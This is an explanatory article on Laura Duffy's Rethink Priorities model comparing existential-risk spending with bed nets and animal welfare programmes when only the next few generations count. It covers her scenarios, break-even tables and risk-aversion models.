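# Laura Duffy's estimate of existential-risk reduction when only the next few generations count

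## The question and the case Duffy set out to test

On 30 October 2023 Laura Duffy, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, published the post *Is x-risk the most cost-effective…?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many give priority to existential risks. These are risks of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, for example from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or advanced AI. The usual argument for that priority rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Duffy asked whether money spent on lowering existential risk still does more good than money spent on the best global health and animal welfare programmes if benefits more than two centuries away are left out.

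Her post belongs to the CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), which the Worldview Investigations Team at Rethink Priorities published in autumn 2023. Expected value is the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. In its introduction to the sequence, Rethink Priorities said the team would examine alternatives to always choosing the option with the highest expected value, and would test the claim that anyone who does choose that way must put existential risk above every other cause. The team did not defend any particular split of money between causes. Duffy's post mainly serves the second aim, though she also reran her comparison for donors who dislike risk.

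Duffy's arithmetic uses two units. Existential-risk researchers often count in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 0.0001. Health economists count in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to early death or illness. The death at 40 of someone who would otherwise have lived in good health to 70 counts as 30 DALYs. A year lived with a condition weighted at 0.5, roughly the weight for major depression, counts as half a DALY. Duffy compares programmes by the DALYs they avert per $1,000.

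### Why anyone would leave out the far future

The value of reducing extinction risk by one basis point depends on which people count. Holden Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good* gives figures of about 8 billion for people alive today, some 80 billion for those who will live over the next ten generations, and, in one estimate, 625 quadrillion for everybody who could ever be born. A one-basis-point reduction therefore saves 800,000 lives in expectation on the first count and 62.5 trillion on the last. If everybody who could ever be born counts, hardly any other use of money can compete with reducing extinction risk.

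That figure assumes humanity lasts long enough to produce all those people, and high existential risk makes this less likely. David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) examines this problem using a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*, which makes the expected value of the whole future *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century, and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing later risk, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r* (this century plus everything after it), so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which cannot exceed the value of a single century, however large the risk.

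If existential risk is high now, reducing it has an astronomical payoff only if the risk will fall to near zero once humanity survives this period. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Under Thorstad's formula, the payoff also depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, drops to 0.1% once the danger has passed, and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the action is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If it lasts 20 centuries, the action is worth only about 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably not reach safety anyway. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

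Two of Duffy's colleagues had raised similar doubts earlier in the CURVE sequence. David Rhys Bernard listed the assumptions behind the time of perils argument and gave reasons to be unsure of them. Arvo Muñoz Morán varied the course of future risk, how long an intervention lowers it, and population growth. According to Rethink Priorities' summary, he found that the value of existential-risk work differs widely between scenarios and is astronomical in only a few.

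A defender of existential-risk work can dispute these doubts, or can set aside the far future entirely and argue that the benefits over the next few generations are enough to justify the work. How much value the second approach leaves out depends, again, on the time of perils. If risk stays at 20% per century forever, the whole future is worth about four centuries like this one, and a window of 120 to 180 years includes a fair part of that value, but if humanity will soon be safe, the window leaves out nearly all of the future's value.

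### The common-sense case

Duffy calls this fallback the common-sense case for spending on existential-risk reduction. She defines it by three conditions:

1. The average population and the quality of life per person stay similar to today's levels or rise slightly above them.
2. Everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years counts equally.
3. In valuing the prevention of existential catastrophe, animals count for nothing at any time, and so do humans who live after the window closes.

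Duffy based the 120- and 180-year figures on when her own descendants might live. She was in her early twenties and assumed about 30 years between generations, so she expected any grandchildren to be born in roughly 40 years. If they lived to 80, they would die about 120 years from now, which is the lower bound. Great-grandchildren would be born around year 70 and great-great-grandchildren around year 100. An 80-year lifespan for the latter gives the upper bound of 180 years. These figures are rough estimates of how far ahead an ordinary person's concern might extend, and there is no ethical reason to choose exactly these numbers.

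Duffy gives full weight to lives up to a cut-off date, including those of people not yet born. Her case therefore differs both from longtermism, which in this debate means a particular concern that humanity's long-term future should go well, and from counting only people who are alive today. Most people who will be living in year 100 do not exist yet, and if humanity dies out next year they never will. A strict "person-affecting" view, on which an action is good only if it is good for someone who exists anyway, would give their lost lives little or no weight. Duffy's cut-off does not depend on a theory about whether bringing happy people into existence is good.

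Duffy thought that if existential-risk work could match the best charities even when only the next few generations count, its supporters would no longer need to rely on the time of perils or any other long-range forecast, and their position would be much stronger. Longtermists would lose little if it could not, because they never proposed to stop counting at year 180. That result would be a problem for anyone who says that the far future is a distraction and that the next few generations settle the matter.

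The third condition, which leaves out animals, is less cautious than it looks. It could raise or lower the estimated value of preventing extinction, since human extinction might end factory farming. Leaving out distant humans can only lower that value, provided their lives would be good. Duffy also leaves animals out of only one side of the comparison, since she counts hens when she values a campaign to get them out of cages.

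### Earlier estimates

Others had estimated the cost-effectiveness of existential-risk work without counting the far future. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) estimated how many years of life extinction would take from the 7.6 billion people then alive. Their mean age was 38 and world life expectancy was 70.5, so each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion life years in all. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project that spends $1 billion every year to reduce that risk to 0.99%. Each year's $1 billion then saves around 330,000 life years in expectation. In his model, saving a life year cost between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. He considered that cost-effective compared with marginal health spending in rich countries, though it compared badly with the best global health programmes.

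In Duffy's units, Lewis's project reduces existential risk by about one hundredth of a basis point per billion dollars. He thought his figures for the size of the risk and the ease of reducing it were conservative, and making either one ten times more favourable cuts the cost roughly tenfold. His conclusion that existential-risk work is not the best buy therefore depends heavily on two guesses. Most people who disagree with it could do so by making a different guess, even if they share his view of population ethics.

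Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, used more optimistic guesses and was still sceptical. He divided the cost of a project by the number of present lives it saves in expectation, which is 8 billion times the reduction in risk. For AI, he borrowed an estimate that spending $100 million a year could cut the risk by a hundredth, assumed 30 years of such spending, and used Ord's figure of 10% for the risk. That comes to $3 billion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, or $375 per life. For bed nets and similar programmes, he used the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of $4,500 per life. Animal welfare came to $450 per human-life equivalent, based on a rough claim that it is ten times as cost-effective as global health.

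On these numbers, AI risk work is twelve times as cost-effective as bed nets and roughly as cost-effective as animal welfare work. Lifland thought the estimates were too fragile to rank causes within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, so he concluded that giving existential risk strong priority may require caring about future people. His caution was justified. Duffy also cites his range of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential-risk work in general, which comes from a proposed fund's target of reducing existential risk by one basis point for $100 million to $1 billion. A target is weak evidence that opportunities this cost-effective exist. Counting lives instead of life years also favours existential-risk work somewhat, because bed nets mostly save small children, who have more years to lose than the average person.

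Lifland was replying in part to the blogger Scott Alexander's *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022). Alexander had argued that talking about future people is an inefficient way to raise concern about something that may soon kill everyone alive. He granted that the two outlooks could in principle favor different projects. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for some $30 million, so a project that needs $30 million to achieve that chance only breaks even. But he doubted that such cases arise in practice, since $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk. Lifland found this far from obvious, because the break-even price equals $3 billion per basis point of risk reduction, only three times the upper end of the proposed fund's target.

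Alexander objected to the whole exercise in a comment under Lifland's post. He argued that ordinary people choosing between preventing their own deaths and getting chickens bigger cages will not consult a cost-effectiveness table. Nor did the effective altruism movement follow such tables, he said, since it then spent more on global health than on animals and AI risk combined. A perfectly consistent philosopher would first have to settle other awkward questions, such as whether an AI catastrophe would be less bad if it ended all animal suffering. Alexander's own longtermism amounted to a feeling that extinction "would be extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland replied that people deciding whether to devote their careers to existential risk deserve sound reasons, and that making the case for it on present lives alone is somewhat dishonest if the calculations do not clearly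 support it.

Alexander and Lifland were partly answering different questions. Alexander's point about persuasion can hold even if Lifland is right about where a donor's next dollar does the most good for people alive today. On the second question, Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours sided with Lifland. He expected spending on existential risk to grow and the easiest opportunities to run out, a point highlighted in the newsletter Future Matters. Given diminishing returns and uncertain estimates, Todd thought there was a good chance that GiveWell's charities save present lives more cheaply than work on existential risk does.

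### What a government would pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a different argument that is easy to confuse with the common-sense case. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they contend that ordinary cost-benefit analysis also justifies far more government spending on catastrophic risk, even if future generations do not matter at all. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

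Governments routinely pay to reduce much smaller dangers than this. The philosopher Will MacAskill gave a version of the calculation in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all by a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley like this kind of argument partly because it justifies only limited spending. A policy based on the value of all future people would demand extreme sacrifices from the living for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept it.

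Passing this test is much easier than beating the best charities. A programme that saves American lives at $1 million each easily meets a $10 million threshold, but the same money given to Lifland's bed nets would save over 200 times as many people. A government protecting its own citizens still has reason to fund the programme, but a donor who cares equally about people everywhere and can spend anywhere in the world does not.

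Duffy took up the donor's question and found that the earlier estimates did not account for how existential-risk work can fail. A single expected value does not show the chance that a project changes nothing or makes a catastrophe more likely, and people can reasonably disagree about how much those chances should matter. She therefore compared twelve hypothetical $100 million projects, some of them quite likely to backfire, with bed nets, cage-free campaigns for hens and two programmes for farmed shrimp. She calls two causes "cost-competitive" when their cost-effectiveness differs by less than a factor of ten. She chose this wide band because she did not think estimates this rough could support a finer ranking.

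## The model and its results for a risk-neutral donor

Duffy describes each existential-risk project with four numbers:

1. The chance that spending $100 million has any effect on existential risk over the next 120 to 180 years.
2. The chance that the effect, if there is one, is good, so that the risk falls.
3. The size of a backfire. If the project raises the risk, this is the increase as a share of the reduction that success would have brought.
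4. The risk that a successful project removes, in basis points per $1 billion. A $100 million project removes a tenth of this.

She combined different values of these numbers into twelve scenarios. All twelve are hypothetical, and none models a particular project on AI or anything else. Four of them show the spread:

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance the effect is good | Backfire relative to success | Basis points per $1 billion on success | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Score and label |
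|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.15 | 13 | 0, extremely plausible and conservative |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 | 3, plausible but less conservative |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 | 5, possible yet not conservative |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 50 to 150 | 72 | 8,525 | 7, implausible |

Each scenario gets points for assumptions that favour existential-risk work. It gets one point each for a 90% chance of having an effect, a 90% chance that the effect is good, and the smaller range of backfires. It gets another point if successful work reduces the risk by 1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion, two points for 5 to 15, four for 50 to 150, and eight for 500 to 1,000. Scenarios with zero or one point are rated the most plausible, followed by those with two or three, then those with four or five. Scenarios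 with six or more are labelled "implausible".

A scenario with a low score can still be unlikely. Scenario 9 scores only four, which makes it "possible", because it assumes a 20% chance of any effect. But its successful projects remove 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion, which Duffy puts outside the range that existential-risk researchers give. Scenario 11 is far more extreme, with an expected reduction of 567 basis points per $1 billion. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), 80,000 Hours guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years was around 10%, or 1,000 basis points. At scenario 11's rate, spending less than $2 billion would eliminate that risk.

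### What a basis point is worth

Duffy ran her calculation as a computer simulation. What follows is a reconstruction of it by hand, which comes close to her figures. The expected reduction in risk is:

P(effect) × [P(good) − P(bad) × backfire size] × mean reduction on success

In scenario 4, success removes 0.5 to 5 basis points per $1 billion. If that range is a 90% interval on a lognormal distribution (one with a long upper tail), its mean is about 2 basis points. On the same assumption, the average backfire is about 0.3 times the size of a success, so the expected reduction is 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.3) × 2, or about 1.6 basis points per $1 billion. The same steps reproduce her figures for the other eleven scenarios, allowing for rounding.

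Scenario 4 averts 188 DALYs per $1,000, or roughly 117 DALYs for each basis point of risk reduction per $1 billion. Scenarios 7 and 10 give almost the same ratio. It probably comes from assuming that 8 billion people would each live for 150 years, for a total of 1.2 trillion years of life. One basis point of that is 120 million years, which at $1 billion is 120 years per $1,000. Scenarios 1 and 2 fit less well, at about 87 and 157 DALYs per basis point, perhaps because projects that usually have no effect produce noisy averages in a simulation.

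This calculation counts all 150 years as saved, which is right only if the catastrophe would otherwise strike immediately. If it would strike in year 120, preventing it saves only the last 30 years of the window. A basis point is then worth about 23 DALYs per $1,000, and scenario 4 is only twice as good as bed nets instead of ten times. If the danger is spread evenly over the window, the value of a basis point roughly halves. Duffy's simulation also includes smaller catastrophes, which may make up part of the difference, but she acknowledges that the timing of risk reductions matters and that she did not model it.

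She also applies each reduction to the total risk over the whole window. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) argues that it is a mistake to use cumulative risk instead of the risk in a single period, and that doing so inflates the value of reducing existential risk. A project that makes the next 20 years safer may not reduce the risk in year 100, so it has to achieve more in those 20 years to cut the total by a basis point. Thorstad also objects to ignoring background risk, since people saved from one catastrophe may die in another. This matters less in so short a window, where even a 17% risk per century from other dangers would remove only about an eighth of the value.

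Counting people who are not yet born makes a larger difference. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counted only people alive at the time and estimated 247 billion life years, about a fifth of Duffy's total. To match bed nets, a project has to remove nearly 0.8 basis points of risk per $1 billion on Lewis's count, but only 0.16 on Duffy's.

### Bed nets, hens and shrimp

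In Duffy's model, the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, averts 19.1 DALYs per $1,000. An existential-risk project averts 117 DALYs per $1,000 for each basis point of risk it removes per $1 billion, so it breaks even with bed nets at 0.16 basis points per $1 billion. Ten times that is 1.6, which is why Duffy says a project becomes ten times as good as bed nets at about 1.5 basis points. Scenario 1 does slightly worse than the nets, scenarios 2 and 3 do two to five times as well, and scenarios 6 to 9 do 20 to 44 times as well.

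The same division gives the break-even points for the animal programmes. Duffy valued each programme twice, once with welfare ranges based on Rethink Priorities' research and once with much lower ones.

| Programme | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Basis points per $1 billion to match it | Basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 19.1 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher welfare range | 1,132 | 9.7 | 97 |
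| Cage-free campaigns, lower welfare range | 73 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Shrimp ammonia treatment, higher welfare range | 1,471 | 13 | 126 |
| Shrimp ammonia treatment, lower welfare range | 18.5 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Shrimp stunning, higher welfare range | 38 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Shrimp stunning, lower welfare range | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

An animal's welfare range is how much better or worse its life can go, as a share of the human range. Duffy's higher estimates for hens run from 0.02 to 1, with a mean of 0.29, and she gives hens about a 90% chance of being sentient. On these figures, cage-free campaigns do six times as much good as existential-risk reduction in scenario 4 and a third more than in scenario 7. Existential-risk reduction does more good than the campaigns in scenarios 10 and 12, but by less than a factor of ten. Scenario 11 is the only one in which it does more than ten times as much good.

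With the lower range for hens, 0.01 to 0.04, the order changes. Scenario 4 is 2.6 times as good as the campaigns, and scenarios 7 and 9 are about eleven times as good. A donor who accepts scenario 4 therefore can't choose between the two causes without deciding how much a hen can suffer.

The shrimp results vary even more. Duffy gives shrimp an average 40% chance of being sentient. If they are, her higher welfare range runs from 0.01 to 2, with a mean of 0.44, which is above the mean for hens. In her companion report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, she explains that this range is also lognormal, so its median is about 0.14. The mean is three times as high because of a small chance that shrimp feel more intensely than humans, and a risk-neutral donor has to give that chance its full weight. Replacing the range with 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the estimated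 value of both shrimp programmes by a factor of about 80.

Stunning shrimp before slaughter spares them suffering in an ice slurry, but slaughter is a small part of a shrimp's life. Harmful levels of ammonia in the water can last much longer, so Duffy estimates that treating this problem is nearly 40 times as cost-effective as stunning. But the ammonia programme is hypothetical, and Duffy did not know its cost, its chance of success or how many shrimp it would reach, so she used the values for stunning. Its estimate is the highest among the comparison programmes but also the most speculative, so the case against existential-risk work should rely on the estimate for hens instead.

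Duffy's rule that causes within a factor of ten are "cost-competitive" strongly affects how these results sound. Scenario 4 is 9.8 times as good as bed nets and counts as competitive with them. Scenario 5 is 10.5 times as good and does not, even though it removes slightly less risk. If the limit were a factor of three, scenario 3 would clearly beat bed nets, and scenario 4 would clearly lose to cage-free campaigns under the higher welfare range. A donor who trusted the averages completely would ignore the band and fund whatever came out highest. The 80-fold swing for shrimp supports Duffy's choice of a wide band, but a project can be "competitive" with bed nets while doing nine times as much good, so the word does not mean "about equal".

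### How much risk money can remove

The results depend most on how many basis points of existential risk $1 billion removes, which nobody has measured. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the CURVE research, Hayley Clatterbuck (2024) said that surveys of existential-risk researchers typically give 0.1 to 10 basis points for an effective project. At 117 DALYs per basis point, a project at the bottom of that range is a little less cost-effective than bed nets, and one at the top is a little more cost-effective than cage-free campaigns under the higher welfare range. The range is therefore too wide to settle how existential-risk projects rank against these alternatives.

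Published figures for particular kinds of work spread even further:

| Basis of the figure | Cost per basis point | Basis points per $1 billion | DALYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, conservative assumption | $83 billion | 0.012 | 1.4 |
| Biosecurity, Lifland's adjustment | $800 million | 1.25 | 146 |
| AI, 80,000 Hours estimate used by Lifland | $300 million | 3.3 | 390 |
| Target of the proposed 0.01% fund | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 to 10 | 117 to 1,170 |
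| AI safety research, Sempere's median | $27 million | 37 | 4,400 |

The biosecurity figure comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which assumed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by a hundredth. Lifland applied this to Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics, which gives a reduction of three basis points for $250 billion. At that price, bed nets are about 14 times as cost-effective as biosecurity. Because the paper called its assumptions conservative, Lifland supposed that the best work might be about 100 times cheaper. That adjustment alone makes biosecurity several times as cost-effective as bed nets.

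Millett and Snyder-Beattie also offer much lower estimates of the risk itself. One, extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, puts the annual chance of extinction at about two in a million, or roughly three basis points over 150 years. If it were right, $1 billion spent on biosecurity could not achieve scenario 7's reduction of 7.2 basis points, because the total risk would be smaller than that. However, Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that historical data leave out future biotechnology, which they consider the main source of danger.

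The AI figure is equally sensitive to the size of the risk. It assumes that $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* notes that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. If $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk regardless of its size, a 0.5% risk gives a reduction of 0.17 basis points per $1 billion, almost exactly the break-even point with bed nets. A 50% risk gives 17 basis points per $1 billion, which beats cage-free campaigns even under the higher welfare range.

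The most optimistic figure comes from Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older piece commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive. Sempere estimated what the AI safety community had cost so far, assuming 300 to 10,000 people paid $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years, and divided that cost by the risk the community had removed. The result ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. But the figure for the risk removed, 0.01% to 2%, is itself a guess. Sempere counted only the community's benefits, but acknowledged that its overall effect might be negative if its warnings drew more companies into building powerful AI.

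Many of the prices in this debate are maximums or targets, not estimates of what money achieves. Sempere distinguishes the most a donor should pay for a basis point of risk reduction before bed nets become the better buy from the lowest price at which one is available. The break-even point in Duffy's model, about $6 billion per basis point, is a maximum of this kind, as are the $3.5 billion that one forum user derived from the value of saving people alive today and the $20 billion attributed to the funder Open Philanthropy. The 0.01% fund's figure is a target. None of these prices is evidence that a project available today beats bed nets.

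### Diminishing returns and other biases

Duffy assumes that every dollar reduces risk by the same amount. Benjamin Todd expected the easiest opportunities to run out, and guessed that once tens of billions of dollars had been spent on reducing existential risk, returns would be 10 to 100 times lower than for the first billion. In his example, the first percentage point of risk reduction costs $10 billion and the next costs $100 billion or more. The reduction per $1 billion therefore falls from 10 basis points to 1 or less. In Duffy's model, that takes the spending from about 60 times as good as bed nets to at most 6 times.

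*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, a paper comparing preparations for such disasters with AI safety, uses a formula for this decline. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If $1 billion buys 3.3 basis points when total spending is $1 billion, it buys about 0.33 basis points when the total reaches $10 billion. That is still twice what it needs to match bed nets, but at $100 billion bed nets are five times as cost-effective. Lifland doubted that AI safety had followed this pattern. He replied to Todd that the field was so immature that there might be no easy opportunities to use up first, and that it was unclear whether past work, other than building up the field, had done more good than harm. His reply is a reason to doubt that returns have fallen steeply, but also to doubt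 that the early money was well spent.

Returns may fall in the other causes too, and Duffy did not model that either. She lists several more assumptions that favour one side or the other. Three help existential-risk work:

- Every project does more good than harm on average.
- A backfire is never larger than the success would have been.
- Even the cautious scenarios give $100 million a fairly high chance of changing the level of risk.

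The limit on backfires matters most in scenario 1, where 45% of effects are harmful. In her simulation, the average backfire is about 0.4 times as large as the average success, and the project averts 13 DALYs per $1,000. If backfires were as large as successes, the reconstruction gives fewer than 5, and if they were more than 1.2 times as large, the project would do harm on average. In scenario 4, the average would stay positive until backfires were nearly nine times as large as successes.

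Duffy assumes that bed nets and animal programmes carry little risk of doing harm, and that $100 million spent on them certainly achieves something, provided, in the case of the animal programmes, that the animals are sentient. The higher welfare ranges presuppose hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter to how well a life goes. She also assumes that cage-free campaigns have become only 20% to 60% less cost-effective since the 2019 estimates. If the true decline is 90%, the campaigns avert only about 140 to 280 DALYs per $1,000 even under the higher welfare ranges, roughly level with scenario 4.

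Her comparison covers only the direct effects of each programme, and many of the inputs are guesses. Even the figure for bed nets, the best supported of them, may be too high. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* considers whether nets and similar programmes repeatedly protect the same high-risk children, while GiveWell's models count a different life saved each time. In the worst case, these programmes save 80% fewer lives than GiveWell thought. That would cut Duffy's figure for bed nets to about 4 DALYs per $1,000. Scenario 1 would then be three times as cost-effective as the nets, and scenario 3 more than 20 times.

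## How risk aversion changes the ranking

A risk-neutral donor ranks projects by expected value, however likely they are to fail. Duffy's companion report on risk aversion for Rethink Priorities, published ten days before her post, opens with a choice that makes many people hesitate to do this. Option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody. B has the higher expected value, at 12 lives against 9.9. That value would still be 12 if B offered a one-in-100-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people.

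People with difference-making risk aversion put extra weight on the chance that their own action achieves nothing or does harm. Choosing A because B will almost certainly save nobody is an example.

"Avoiding the worst" risk aversion can favour the long shot instead. Suppose B would save only 900 people, lowering its expected value to 9. A donor might still choose it, because 900 deaths would be so terrible that even a small chance of preventing them deserves extra weight. This donor wants to avoid the worst states of the world, regardless of who causes or prevents them.

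Ambiguity aversion is extra caution when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Duffy adds an option C, with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of killing 1,800. On those estimates, C saves a net 18 lives on average, more than A or B. But if both chances were really 2%, C would lose a net 12 lives on average, so an ambiguity-averse donor may avoid it.

Existential-risk projects have the same features as B and C. In scenario 4, a successful $100 million project lowers the risk by about 0.2 basis points, so even a success has only about a 1-in-50,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A project could also backfire.

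### Crediting only the catastrophes averted

Duffy built four models of risk aversion. Two of them credit a project only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

Duffy developed one of these, difference-making risk-weighted expected utility (DMREU), with her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck. It adapts the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility (REU). *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) illustrates REU with a trip to the beach. The trip is worth 2 if the weather is cold (a 20% chance), 3 if it is warm (40%) and 6 if it is hot (40%), so its expected value is 4. This can also be calculated in steps: 2 for certain, plus an 80% chance of 1 more, plus a 40% chance of another 3. REU lets people give each step more or less weight than its probability. If a cautious person squares the probabilities, the steps get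 weights of 1, 0.64 and 0.16, and the trip is worth only 3.12.

In general, for outcomes ordered from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *u*ₙ:

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

The function *r* turns probabilities into weights. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. DMREU applies the formula to the difference the donor makes, so an outcome the donor doesn't change counts as zero, however good or bad the world is.

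Duffy explains levels of risk aversion by asking how likely a gamble must be to save 1,000 people before someone prefers it to saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral donor needs a chance of just over 1%, while a donor with the low level of risk aversion in her post needs 3%.

If risk aversion is modelled with the weighting function *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k*, and *k* is about 1.31, a 3% chance gets a weight of 1%, which makes the two options equal. A 1-in-50,000 chance then gets a weight of about 1 in 1.5 million, roughly a thirtieth of its probability. A small chance of the worst outcome instead gets a weight about 1.31 times its probability.

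In scenario 4, the project has about a 16-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, roughly thirty times its 0.54-in-a-million chance of causing one. Risk-averse weighting changes these figures to about 0.5 and 0.7 in a million, which makes the project look slightly harmful. Its value falls from 188 DALYs averted per $1,000 to about −2, though Duffy's simulation gives about +2.

Her other model of this type uses weighted linear utility (WLU), from a 2023 paper by Bottomley and Williamson. WLU gives an outcome more weight the greater its harm. DMREU bases the weight on the outcome's probability and rank, so making the worst outcome twice as bad does not change its weight.

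One commenter on the companion report argued against crediting only averted catastrophes, because nobody can know whether a particular action averted one. The commenter said donors should judge actions by the probabilities they have beforehand. The second point is not quite fair to Duffy, because DMREU and WLU also use such probabilities.

A more serious problem is that the penalty depends on how a donor divides up the work. Suppose 1,000 projects each cut the risk by 1 in 50,000 and their effects add up. Together they cut it by 2 percentage points. The illustrative function divides the weight of a 2% chance by only about 3.4, compared with thirty for each project alone, so a funder could approve the whole programme but reject every project in it. Duffy accepts that the right model may lie between judging projects separately and judging them together, since a project can be a necessary part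 of a series that averts a catastrophe, but she found this hard to model.

### Crediting changes in probability

Duffy thinks it is quite reasonable to object that her first two models are too risk-averse. Her third, expected difference made (EDM), values a project by how much it changes the probability of a catastrophe. A 1-in-50,000 reduction in risk counts as a definite gain, worth 1/50,000 as much as averting a catastrophe. The remaining uncertainty is whether the project changes the risk, in which direction, and by how much.

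EDM deals with that uncertainty through ambiguity aversion. Duffy generates many estimates of a project's effect and combines them, giving extra weight to the worst. Buchak describes a simple version of this method for someone with conflicting forecasts. If the beach trip is worth 4.7 on the most favorable forecast and 3.3 on the least favorable, a person with maximum ambiguity aversion values it at 3.3.

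Putting extra weight on the worst estimates reduces the value of reliable projects only slightly. In scenario 4, the project has an 81% chance of lowering the risk and a 9% chance of raising it. In scenario 1, the project has an 11% chance of lowering the risk, a 9% chance of raising it, and an 80% chance of changing nothing, so the extra weight removes a much larger share of its value.

The fourth model represents "avoiding the worst" risk aversion by applying Buchak's REU to states of the world. Its eight states combine three uncertainties: whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. Duffy can add ambiguity aversion to this model too, because the background level of risk and the projects' effects are so uncertain.

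### The results

The table gives some of the results in Duffy's post for Rethink Priorities. Its entries are base-10 logarithms of the value per $1,000, so 2 means 100 units and 3 means 1,000. A negative entry, such as −2 for −100 units, means that a project is worse than doing nothing. Entries are best compared within a row, because the units can differ between models.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 7 | Scenario 9 | Bed nets | Cage-free campaigns, higher welfare range | Cage-free campaigns, lower welfare range |
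|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| DMREU, low | −0.9 | 0.3 | −1.2 | −2.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| WLU, low | −0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −2.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| EDM, lower ambiguity aversion | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| EDM, higher ambiguity aversion | −1.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 | −2.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| REU, moderate | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
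| REU, moderate, with higher ambiguity aversion | −0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

In seven of the twelve scenarios, a project that has any effect has a 45% chance of doing harm. The value of all seven turns negative under both DMREU and WLU, even at these low levels of risk aversion. Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but under WLU scenario 7 is still worth about 100 units per $1,000, while scenario 9 is worth about −500.

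Higher stakes do not make up for a project's riskiness, because they increase the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. The companion report includes a risky project whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. It has the highest expected value of any programme in that report and the worst score under moderate difference-making risk aversion.

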